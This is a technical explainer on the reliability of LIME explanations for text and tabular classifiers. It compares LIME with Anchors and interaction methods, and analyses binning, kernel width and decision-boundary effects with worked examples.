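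A positive coefficient for "bad" is arguably correct. LIME is meant to explain one prediction, and in this sentence "bad" supports the positive rating, since deleting it lowers the probability of that rating from 0.8 to 0.3. A negative bar for "bad" would describe how the classifier treats the word in other sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues take this view of their LSTM chart.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat the same kind of result as an error. Their example is a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". They object that methods with one score per word, including LIME, miss the interaction between "never" and "fails" and attribute positive sentiment to each word. But masking "never" turns the rating negative, so "never" does support the positive rating there. They are right that the chart leaves out the reason, which is that the two words work as a unit.

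A more practical objection is that users will apply a coefficient from one sentence to others. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) raise this problem with LIME, their own method, in *Anchors*. The paper shows LIME explanations of an LSTM's predictions for two sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". "Not" has a positive coefficient in the first explanation, so a reader might wrongly expect it to make the second sentence more positive. Ribeiro et al. call this "unclear coverage", because the explanation does not indicate which other inputs it applies to.

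The explanation of the first sentence can be accurate and still mislead a reader who treats a local coefficient as a general one. Drawing more samples would not prevent this mistake.

### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 remedy is to replace the weights with a rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad.", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the LSTM predicts "positive". They call such a rule an anchor if it holds for the instance and the prediction almost always stays the same while the rest of the text changes. Formally, a rule $A$ is an anchor for the instance $x$ if

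$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr] \ge \tau, \qquad A(x) = 1$$

In this formula, $f$ returns the predicted class, not a probability. $D(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered copies that still satisfy the rule, and the expression in brackets is 1 when a copy gets the same class as the original. The left side is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. Among rules that meet this threshold, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to a random altered copy.

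Unlike LIME, the 2018 paper's method makes copies by replacing words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, so each copy is a complete sentence of the same length. The 95% is a share of these artificial sentences, so it doesn't guarantee that 95% of real reviews containing "not" and "bad" will get a positive rating. In a real review, the two words may be far apart and unrelated.

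The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. In the worked example, suppose each copy hides each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. A rule that requires only "not" has a precision of 50%, because "bad" remains in half the copies and the classifier predicts "negative" without it. A rule that requires only "bad" also has a precision of 50%. Requiring both words raises the precision to 100%, so the search can stop.

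With a real classifier the precision is unknown, so the search estimates it by querying the classifier on samples. Most queries test the leading candidate and its closest rival, until the estimates show with high confidence which is better. The full version keeps the ten best candidates at each step (a beam search), so that a poor first word doesn't determine the result, and returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

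### Do people predict better with rules?

The 2018 paper tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do on new inputs. The 26 participants had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tabular data, one to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 and the other to predict whether a released prisoner is arrested again. The other two used a system that answers questions about a picture. Participants saw one or two explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". In the table, "correct" is the share of predictions that were right, and "attempted" is the share of cases in which participants made a prediction.

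| Task and number of explanations | Correct, LIME | Correct, Anchors | Attempted, LIME | Attempted, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First picture, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

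In every task, people attempted more predictions with LIME explanations than with Anchors, and in four of the six rows they were wrong much more often. On the first picture, they did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation, where they got 61.5% of their predictions right. Predictions also took longer with LIME. After one explanation of the income model, they took 28.5 seconds on average, compared with 13.0 for Anchors. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred Anchors.

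This supports the concern that users apply LIME's coefficients too widely, but it is indirect evidence about negation. The study was small, none of its tasks involved sentiment, and LIME did as well as Anchors in two of the six rows.

In the same paper, simulated users who applied LIME's linear model to every new table row were right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time, depending on the data and the classifier, compared with 93.4% to 99.7% for Anchors. The researchers then let the LIME users skip cases where the linear model was not confident, and tuned the confidence cut-off until LIME's precision matched that of Anchors. Neither method then clearly covered a larger share of cases. LIME's weights therefore contained comparable information, but users needed to know when to rely on them. Real users could not have tuned the cut-off this way, because the tuning used the test data.

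### Where rules fall short

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that predictions near a decision boundary may need long and very specific rules. In their example, the income model gives a person a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to this person's data changes the prediction, so the anchor needs nine conditions, including age range, occupation, education and country. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else and shows little more than that the case is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable here because it can give more insight, although users may still generalise from it incorrectly.

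A borderline review could have the same problem. If a classifier gives "not bad" a probability of only 0.52, many other words in the review can push the prediction below 0.5, and the rule has to include enough of them to prevent this. The rule also treats 0.52 and 0.99 alike, since it uses only the predicted class.

Rules can also leave out words that matter. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that outputs "positive" if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". They ran LIME and Anchors 100 times each on a review containing all three words. LIME gave all three positive coefficients, with the largest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word is enough for a positive prediction and a shorter rule covers more cases. A user checking whether the classifier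 had learned "not bad" would have found some evidence in LIME's chart but none in the Anchors rule.

Lopardo and Garreau also found that repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Their classifier required both "very" and "good", and they gave it sentences of the form "Food is very very very very good!" With four occurrences of "very", the anchor contained both words, but with five it contained only "good". The software hides each occurrence separately with probability 1/2, so at least one of four remains with probability 15/16, or 93.75%. This is just below the 95% threshold, so "good" does not qualify alone. With five occurrences, the probability rises to 31/32, or 96.9%, and it does. LIME does not have this problem in its default mode, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

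Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME identified the most important words better than Anchors did on ordinary logistic regressions, which have no interactions between words. LIME was also faster, averaging 0.73 seconds per film review, while Anchors averaged about 34 seconds. The theory of Anchors is most developed for similar models. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) proves that Anchors gives meaningful results on linear models and leaves other kinds of model to future work.

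### Negation in transformers

Recent tests of LIME on transformers cover sentiment in general more than negation. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, explained the predictions of a BERT classifier, an early transformer, on 50 sentences from film reviews. They measured how well each method's scores picked out the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. LIME scored 0.510, and the researchers' own method scored 0.681. Their method uses a language model to fill the gaps left by hidden words, so that the classifier always receives fluent text.

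By its score, LIME ranked words no better than random, but that score may be misleading. The paper gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, which is not the default of the text version, so the result may not apply to the package as most people use it. LIME also scored 0.336 on toxic posts and 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Mihaila and colleagues attribute these low scores to broken text that carries no signal, but a lack of signal should give scores near 0.5. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that LIME tended to rank the marked words last, which could happen if some coefficients referred to the opposite class. In a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, the same mistake would pull the average towards 0.5.

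Agreement with annotators is also a doubtful way to judge LIME's explanations of negated sentences. An annotator may mark "not bad" as the reason for a positive label while the classifier relies on something else, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. Mihaila and colleagues do not report results for negated sentences separately. A direct test would query the classifier on sentences such as "This is not bad." with and without each word, and compare the measured effects with LIME's coefficients.

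Research on the internals of language models gives some reason to treat a negated phrase as a unit. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention in the middle layers (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different words) makes words that express the negated concept more likely. This suggests that the models construct a meaning for the whole phrase rather than only suppressing the concept that "not" negates. If a sentiment classifier does the same with "not bad", its output depends on the meaning of the whole phrase, which no single-word feature can represent.

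### Scores for pairs of words

One remedy is to give the surrogate a term for the pair. In the worked example, a surrogate with one extra feature for "not and bad" would fit every copy perfectly and return the original −0.2, −0.4 and +0.9. A decision tree could also represent the pair by splitting first on "not" and then on "bad". But the number of separate pair terms grows quickly. A review with 20 distinct words has 190 possible pairs, and one with 250 has over 31,000, far more than LIME can estimate from its 5,000 samples without further assumptions.

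Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few combinations of words have a noticeable effect. It masks words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals. These patterns let SPEX identify the important combinations without listing all the others. In the "never fails" sentence, it reports the two words as a pair.

They also tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared it with LIME and other methods. For each review, they masked words at random 10,000 times and measured how well each method's surrogate predicted the classifier's output. On reviews too long for older interaction methods, SPEX was significantly more accurate than methods that score single words. Across its three data sets, the improvement was up to 20%. This is good evidence that interactions matter in sentiment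 classification, but the results are averages over whole reviews and do not show how much of the improvement comes from negation. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs less computation, also found more influential features than a single-word regression on reviews of 256 to 512 words.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, instead explain the single-word scores by measuring how much each one depends on each of the other words. One version of their method starts from Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every order in which one could add the words to an empty text. In the worked example, "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before "not" and raises it by 0.5 in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.05.

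That number by itself is as uninformative as LIME's +0.176. The method then splits it into −0.40 from "bad" alone and +0.45 from the presence of "not". For "not", the Shapley value of +0.25 splits into −0.20 and +0.45. These splits show that both words are negative by themselves and that their combination makes the rating positive.

Baniecki and colleagues applied a related version to Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, using 21 prompts, one of which asks for the sentiment of a travel review that calls a trip "not bad". This version uses the model's internals, so it does not work on a black box. Word pairs that people had marked as belonging together ranked near the top more often with the pair scores than with the single-word scores. They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would also need tests of faithfulness.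 They add that interaction scores require more computation and more effort from the reader. A text of 20 words has 380 of these scores, one for each ordered pair, whereas a default LIME chart has at most ten bars.

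## How does LIME explain a row in a table?

LIME alters a row in a table by giving it new values, since it has no words to delete. The package needs a set of other rows, usually the classifier's training data, to find plausible values. The surrogate is still a weighted linear model of ones and zeros, but a one now means that a value lies in the same range as the original row's value.

### Bins and perturbed samples

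By default, LIME cuts each numerical column into quartile bins, according to its documentation. Three bin edges split the training rows into four groups of equal size, so a quarter of a bank's applicants have incomes below the lowest edge. The chart then shows a range instead of just a column name. Sokol and Flach (2020) give "15 < age < 18" as an example of such a readable feature in *Explainability Fact Sheets*.

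LIME builds each perturbed sample one column at a time. It picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. The mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin set the shape of the curve. LIME sends the resulting row of values to the black box. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value is in the same bin as the instance's. The table shows one perturbed sample for an applicant aged 41 with an income of 52,000 and a debt of 8,000.

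| Column | Bin edges | Instance | Perturbed sample | Same bin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand) | 30, 45, 60 | 52 | 71 | 0 |
| Age | 28, 39, 52 | 41 | 47 | 1 |
| Debt (thousand) | 2, 6, 14 | 8 | 1.3 | 0 |

If the black box gives this sample a 0.9 probability of approval, the surrogate has to predict 0.9 from the values 0, 1, 0. LIME gets the black box's probabilities for 4,999 such samples, adds the original row, weights all 5,000 and fits a ridge regression, as it does for text.

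A column of categories, such as type of employment, needs no bins. LIME draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data and records a one if the draw matches the instance's category. If 80% of the applicants are employees and 15% are self-employed, an employee's samples will match on this column 80% of the time, and a self-employed applicant's only 15%.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse this default procedure for numerical columns. They point out that LIME samples each column independently, so the samples do not preserve the correlations in the data. A sampled row may describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The black box was not trained on such rows, so its output for them is as doubtful as a sentiment classifier's rating of a broken sentence. The truncated Gaussian may also fit some columns poorly, such as financial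 ones with many extreme values.

### How local is the explanation?

The weight of a perturbed sample depends only on $m$, the number of columns in which its bin differs from the instance's. With $d$ columns and the default kernel width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, it is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\,(0.75\sqrt{d}\,)^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{1.125\,d}\right)$$

A sample that shares no bin at all with the instance has $m = d$. Its weight is $e^{-0.89}$, or about 0.41, however many columns the table has. In the text version, a copy that has lost every word has a weight of 0.0003. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$, which is slightly wider than the documented value and would raise the lowest weight to 0.51.)

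High weights are also rare. A sample matches the instance on any one column with probability 1/4, so with ten columns only about one sample in a million matches on all of them. About 98% of the samples differ from the instance in at least five columns, and their weights lie between 0.41 and 0.64. The kernel therefore favours close samples only slightly, and the fit resembles an ordinary regression on rows from the whole range of the data.

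LIME's distance measure is also crude. If an applicant's income is 52,000, a sample with an income of 46,000 counts as identical on that column, while samples with 61,000 and 200,000 count as equally different.

Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. They show that as the width approaches zero, all coefficients shrink to zero and can change sign along the way. In their test on a wine data set, one of the first four coefficients for a kernel regressor (a smooth non-linear model) changed sign as the width varied. A wide kernel avoids this but makes the explanation less local. They note that once the kernel is wide enough, the width is redundant and every sample could simply be given a weight of 1.

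### A loan example with one column

With a single yes-or-no feature, the coefficient is simply a difference between two averages. The surrogate can return only two values, the intercept $\beta_0$ when the feature is 0 and $\beta_0 + \beta_1$ when it is 1. Least squares sets each of them to the average output of the black box in that group of samples, so

$$\beta_1 = \text{average over samples in the instance's bin} - \text{average over all other samples}$$

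The weights make no difference here, because all samples within a group have the same weight. The ridge penalty is negligible.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income. It assigns an approval probability of 1 to every applicant who earns more than 50,000 and 0 to everyone else. The bin edges are at 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that LIME draws values uniformly within each bin. The average approval probability is then 0 in the two lowest bins and 1 in the highest. In the bin from 45,000 to 60,000, it is 10/15, or 0.67, because two thirds of the bin lies above the 50,000 cut-off.

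For an applicant in that bin, the coefficient for approval is $0.67 - (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = +0.33$. For an applicant in the top bin, it is $1 - (0 + 0 + 0.67)/3 = +0.78$.

| Income (thousand) | Decision | Coefficient for approval | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | refused | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 46 | refused | +0.33 | 0.67 |
| 52 | approved | +0.33 | 0.67 |
| 61 | approved | +0.78 | 1.00 |

The applicants who earn 46,000 and 52,000 are on opposite sides of the decision boundary but get the same explanation. The model rejected the first solely because of a low income, yet the chart shows the income range as evidence for approval. The coefficient is accurate in the sense that applicants who earn between 45,000 and 60,000 do better on average than those in the other bins, but it doesn't describe this applicant.

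Between 44 and 46, by contrast, the coefficient jumps from −0.56 to +0.33, although the model refuses both applicants with the same probability. The coefficient changes at the bin edges, which depend on the distribution of incomes in the training data and not on the bank's cut-off. If an edge were at 50 instead of 45, the applicants at 46 and 52 would get −0.67 and +0.67, and the explanation would be right for both.

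A careful user could notice the problem at 46, because the surrogate estimates 0.67 where the model gives 0. The weighted $R^2$ is only about 0.11 in this bin, compared with 0.61 in the top one. The package actually draws from a truncated Gaussian. If the training incomes are spread evenly across the middle bin, these draws concentrate near its centre, at 52.5, so more of them exceed the cut-off and the coefficients change from +0.33 and +0.78 to about +0.40 and +0.75.

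### Same bins, same explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this holds for any number of columns and any black box with a bounded output. As with text, the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but here the instance affects their limits only through the bins its values fall in. Two applicants who share a bin in every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The original row is one of the 5,000 samples, but a single row hardly affects the fit. Using a kernel regressor on the wine data, the researchers explained one wine, generated another with different values in the same bins, and found the two explanations indistinguishable.

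When two rows fall in the same bins, the surrogate gives them the same output, so it cannot be right about both unless the black box does too. However, the explanation is completely stable within a bin, and a small change to the input usually leaves every value in its bin. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this stability an advantage of LIME, but they expect quite different explanations for close rows on either side of a bin edge. They suggest that these jumps could explain the poor input stability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported.

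A small change to a row is more likely to cross a bin edge when the table has more columns. A value that moves by one percentile of the training data has about a 3% chance of crossing one of the three edges. If the values in ten independent columns all move this far, the chance that at least one changes bins is about 26%, and with twenty columns it is 46%.

*Want robust explanations?* (Jobson, 2022) likewise warns that explanations near bin edges can be unstable even where the model's predictions are stable. Jobson's remedy addresses another cause, the jagged outputs of models such as random forests. He added small random noise to each row 100 times, averaged the forest's predictions and used LIME to explain the averages. On a data set of Boston house prices, a measure of how sharply explanations differ between rows fell from 2.78 to 2.60. Jobson calls the improvement substantial, but it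 is only about 6%, and he describes the experiments as preliminary. Smoothing could not remove the jump in the loan example, because blurring the cut-off at 50 would barely alter the average approval in each bin, and the coefficient would still change abruptly at 45.

More bins make the ranges narrower, so each explanation covers fewer different cases. But the averages become noisier, because with ten bins per column only about 500 of the 5,000 samples match the instance on a given column, compared with 1,250 for four bins. More bins also create more edges that a value can cross.

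### Linear models and unused columns

Some of the theory is reassuring. If the black box is linear, with a learned weight $\lambda_j$ for column $j$, then LIME's coefficient for that column is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \bigl(\text{mean value in the instance's bin} - \text{average of the means in the other bins}\bigr)$$

In this formula, a column's coefficient does not depend on the other columns or the kernel width. The formula also implies that a column with a learned weight of zero gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded black box, linear or not, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a column the model does not use. When they trained a kernel regressor on the wine data without its last six columns, LIME gave all six coefficients close to zero.

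The proof guarantees this precision only for a very large number of perturbed samples, more than $10^{16}$ with ten columns, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1. In practice, 5,000 were plenty, and the average of 100 runs on linear models with 10 or 20 columns matched the predicted coefficients.

The length of a bar still has to be interpreted carefully, because the factor in brackets depends on the bin. Suppose a linear credit score rises by 0.01 for every thousand in income, and the mean incomes in the four bins are 20, 37.5, 52.5 and 75 thousand. An applicant in the third bin gets a coefficient of $0.01 \times (52.5 - 44.2) = +0.08$, and one in the top bin gets +0.38. The coefficients for the two lower bins are −0.35 and −0.12. A long bar can therefore mean that the model relies heavily on a column, or that the applicant's value is far from the average.

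### How an important column can vanish

If the mean of the instance's bin equals the average of the other means, the factor in brackets is zero, and the column disappears from the explanation whatever its learned weight. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this with a linear model of ten columns whose training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. They explained the model's prediction for the same row, with values near the middle, using four bins per column and then five. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

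Five equal bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. A value near the middle lies in the bin with mean 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the factor is 0. Four equal bins, the default setting, have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A value of 1 lies in the third bin, and the other three means average −0.83, so the factor is $2.5 - (-0.83) = 3.33$. For a value of −1, the factor is −3.33. The default setting therefore also has a problem at the centre of the data, because the coefficient changes sign as the value crosses the median.

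The kernel width can have the same effect in a different version of LIME. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg studied weights that depend on the distance between the sample and the instance instead of on matching bins. Their black-box model was $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, applied to a table with ten columns. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of the two columns that matter were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were zero. With a width of 0.53, the second column's coefficient also dropped to zero, but the first column's did not. A user would conclude that $x_2$ had no effect on the model's output, although it affects the output as strongly as $x_1$.

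This happens because the kernel shifts the weighted centre of the samples. With a wide kernel the centre is near the mean of the data, and as the kernel narrows it moves towards the instance. If it reaches the midpoint of the instance's bin on the way, the weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal, and their difference is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the width at which this occurs for column $j$:

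$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{2x_j - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+ - 2\mu_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the data, $x_j$ is the instance's value, and $q_-$ and $q_+$ are the edges of its bin. If the right-hand side is negative, no width cancels the column. For data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 0.6 lies in the bin from 0 to 0.674, and the critical width is about 0.88. At smaller widths, a column that raises the output gets a negative coefficient.

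The package itself bases its weights on the number of matching bins, so for a linear model no kernel width can cancel a column in this way. The number of bins is a bigger concern for users of the standard package.

### Misleading explanations of trees

A decision tree divides the table into rectangular regions and gives every row in a region the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on two columns to predict a target that was flat except for one bump. For a row near the bump, LIME correctly gave high coefficients. It also gave the first column a high coefficient for two rows far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat in every direction. The only thing those rows shared with the bump was the bin of their first value.

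LIME can give a feature a nonzero coefficient even when changing that feature alone could not change the prediction. For example, a hypothetical fraud model flags an application only if the income is between 45,000 and 60,000 and the applicant is in the youngest quarter. For a 58-year-old who earns 50,000, the model outputs 0, and it would do so at any income. But LIME also varies the age. Among its samples in the applicant's income bin, the young ones have about 22% of the weight, and the model flags all of them. It flags none of the samples in other income bins. LIME therefore gives the applicant's income range a coefficient of +0.22 for "fraud", compared with +0.34 for an applicant whom the model does flag.

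The +0.22 is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know whether a different income would have changed this result. It could still be defended as the average effect of the income range across LIME's samples, much like the coefficient of "bad" in "This is not bad." Garreau and von Luxburg consider such artefacts undesirable and suggest that a distance based on actual values might reduce them.

They add that the artefacts are less visible in tables with many columns, where a row rarely shares many bins with a distant region. This is true of regions that are narrow in many columns at once, but the regions of a shallow tree usually depend on only a few columns. If the fraud model's table had ten columns and the tree still used only income and age, the misleading coefficient would be about +0.24, slightly higher than before. LIME's explanation of a random forest averages these artefacts over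 the trees, so errors from different trees may partly cancel.

### Randomness within the bins

Tabular LIME has a source of noise that the text version lacks. Two table samples with the same string of ones and zeros can have different values and get different outputs from the black box, whereas two copies of a text with the same string are identical. The surrogate's only inputs are these strings, so it cannot fit this part of the variation in the outputs, which acts as random error.

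In the loan example, about 1,250 of the 5,000 samples fall into the bin from 45 to 60, and each has a two-thirds chance of approval. The bin's average approval varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Combined with noise from the other bins, this gives the coefficient of +0.33 a standard deviation of about 0.015, so most runs would return a value between 0.30 and 0.36. For the applicant at 61, every sample in that applicant's bin is approved, so the bin's average is always 1. The only noise comes from the other bins, which give the coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.007.

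That much variation would not mislead anyone about a single column, but with several columns it can change the order of two bars of similar length. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but the explanation still does not distinguish 46 from 52.

### Turning the bins off

Users can turn off binning by setting `discretize_continuous` to `False`. LIME then draws each numerical value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of its column, and fits the surrogate to the values themselves, measured in standard deviations. Each coefficient is then the change in probability for an increase of one standard deviation. Distances also depend on the actual values, so a sample just across a former bin edge now counts as close.

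For the loan model, suppose the incomes have a mean of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 22,000, which puts the quartiles close to 30, 45 and 60 thousand. With the default kernel width and unlimited samples, the results are:

| Income (thousand) | Decision | Coefficient without bins | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | refused | +0.61 | 0.32 |
| 46 | refused | +0.63 | 0.38 |
| 52 | approved | +0.66 | 0.56 |
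| 61 | approved | +0.61 | 0.82 |

The jump between 44 and 46 is gone, and the surrogate's estimate is now on the correct side of 0.5 for all four applicants. This is an improvement, but a model with one column and one cut-off is about the easiest case for a straight line to fit. A finite sample would also make the slope vary near the decision boundary.

One disadvantage is that the coefficient no longer refers to the applicant's own value. It is positive for all four applicants because more income helps everyone. The user has to compare an income of 46,000 with a reference such as the mean to learn whether it counted for or against the applicant. A range such as "45 < income ≤ 60" with a signed bar is easier to read, although the loan example shows that it can be wrong.

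A straight line also can't capture effects that reverse direction. Suppose an insurance model predicts high risk for the youngest and oldest quarters of drivers and low risk for the rest. With bins, a driver in the second quarter gets a coefficient of $0 - (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = -0.67$ for high risk, which is reasonable. Without bins, the slope for a driver of average age is zero if the ages are symmetric around the mean, so age seems not to matter.

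The package's column selection can also hide a feature. If the user asks for more than six features, the default method ranks them by the size of the slope multiplied by the instance's value. That value is always 1 with bins, but without them it is the distance from the column's mean. An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however steep the slope, and income is dropped first if the table has more columns than the user asked to see.

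With the bins off, LIME still centres its samples on the mean of the training data rather than on the instance. If the row is average in every column, a sample at the average squared distance from it has a weight of about 0.41. If the row is two standard deviations from the mean in every column, the corresponding weight is only 0.01, and a few unusually close samples dominate the fit. The setting `sample_around_instance` centres the samples on the instance and restores the weight of 0.41. With the bins on, as they are by default, the package accepts the setting but ignores it.

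## Why would explanations be less reliable near a decision boundary?

LIME's coefficients depend on where its samples fall whenever the classifier's output is non-linear. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, for linear regression in general, the location of the samples affects the fitted slope if and only if the true response is not a straight line. A curve's slope changes along its length, so the fitted slope depends on which stretch the samples come from.

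LIME is likely to have trouble near a decision boundary because many classifiers return probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most inputs and switch between them over a short distance. LIME's fit does not treat a probability of 0.5 differently from any other. If a classifier's probability rose in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.7, LIME would have no difficulty fitting it, even at the decision boundary.

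### A sudden change in probability

Take a black box with one numerical feature that outputs 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 everywhere else. It has two decision boundaries, and the output jumps at both. Suppose that LIME runs without bins, draws its samples from a Gaussian centred on the instance $c$ with standard deviation $h$, and gives them all the same weight. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse this version of LIME. They prove that, with unlimited samples, the coefficient is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the feature:

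$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a, f(a))}{h^2} = \frac{1}{h^2}\int_{-1}^{1}(a-c)\,p(a)\,da$$

Here $a$ is a sample and $p$ is the Gaussian density. The integral runs only from −1 to 1 because the output is 0 elsewhere. The derivative of a Gaussian density is $p'(a) = -(a-c)\,p(a)/h^2$, so the expression is the integral of $-p'(a)$, which is

$$\beta = p(-1) - p(1)$$

The slope therefore depends only on how densely the samples fall at the two jumps. The upward jump at −1 increases the slope, and the downward jump at 1 decreases it.

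| Width $h$ | Slope at 0.9 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.76 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

At 0.9, the narrowest neighbourhood reaches only the jump at 1, and many samples fall close to it, so the slope is steep. At a width of 2, the samples cover both jumps, with densities of 0.13 and 0.20, and the two effects nearly cancel. As with Kopper's two slopes, drawing more samples would not make the slopes at these two widths agree.

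The slope at 0.9 still depends on the width as the neighbourhood narrows further. It is steepest, at −2.42, when the width is 0.1, which is the distance to the jump. At a width of 0.03 it is only −0.05, because hardly any samples reach the jump.

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. Their data has two features, of which only the first, $x$, affects the class, and one class lies between two regions of the other. They compare LIME's explanations at kernel widths of 1 and 2 for two points near the class boundaries and one in the interior of the outer class. The coefficient of $x$ changes considerably with the width at the two boundary points, but the explanation of the interior point stays the same.

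This example clearly shows that LIME's explanations can be sensitive to its settings near a boundary, though it covers only three hand-picked points. The explanations also change only in magnitude. LIME identifies $x$ as the important feature at both widths, so a user who wanted to know which feature mattered would get the right answer with either.

The explanation at the interior point is stable only because the point is far from the boundary relative to the width of the neighbourhood. In the one-feature example, the point at 3 is two units from the nearest jump, and its slope changes from −0.05 to −0.09 when the width increases from 1 to 2. For the point at 6, the slope changes from 0.00 to −0.01.

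Distance to the boundary therefore has to be measured in units of the neighbourhood's width, and the package's default neighbourhood is wide. With binning off and the samples centred on the instance, weighting the package's Gaussian samples by the kernel is equivalent to drawing unweighted samples from a narrower Gaussian. The narrower Gaussian's width is 0.6 standard deviations for a table with one column and 0.92 for a table with ten. If a boundary cuts one of the ten columns at its mean, and that column is normally distributed, about 64% of the rows are within one width of the boundary.

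Steepness can also make explanations of neighbouring instances differ. Agarwal and colleagues prove that moving the instance a distance $\Delta$ changes the coefficients by at most $\Delta \times G/(2h)$, where $G$ is the steepest gradient of the black box. This bound is looser for steep classifiers and narrow neighbourhoods. In the one-feature example, moving the instance from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the slope from −1.76 to −1.21 at a width of 0.2, but only from −0.33 to −0.31 at a width of 1.

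A bound of this kind limits the worst case but does not indicate how often it occurs. Agarwal and colleagues found in experiments that narrower sampling made explanations robust with fewer samples, which seems to suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that a smooth model is almost linear within a small neighbourhood, so the random draw matters less.

### Bends and second boundaries

A steep change alone affects the size of the coefficients but not their order. Suppose the boundary is straight and the probability depends only on a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression. Every gradient then points in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues show that the coefficients equal the average gradient over the samples, so they point in that direction too. With unlimited samples, the ratio between two coefficients is therefore the same at every width and for every instance.

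The order of the features in an explanation can change if the boundary bends. Suppose that a bank approves applicants only if their income and savings are both above a cut-off. Ann's income is 0.2 standard deviations above the cut-off and her savings are 0.4 above. Ben's figures are the reverse, and the bank approves them both. The coefficient of income is the density of the samples at the income cut-off, multiplied by the share of samples with enough savings. The coefficient of savings is calculated the same way, with the two features swapped.

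| Width $h$ | Ann: income | Ann: savings | Ben: income | Ben: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.115 |

With the narrow neighbourhood, income is five times as important as savings for Ann and the reverse is true for Ben, although the two applicants are similar and both were approved. This difference may be accurate, because Ann is closer to losing her approval through a drop in income, and Ben through a drop in savings. The wide neighbourhood gives them almost the same explanation, but the bars for income and savings are then nearly equal in length, so a little sampling noise could reverse their ranking.

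*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and receive the same diagnosis. The most important feature differs between the patients when the boundary is jagged but is the same when the boundary is smoothed. The example is a drawing, not an experiment, and it uses the gradient rather than LIME to measure importance.

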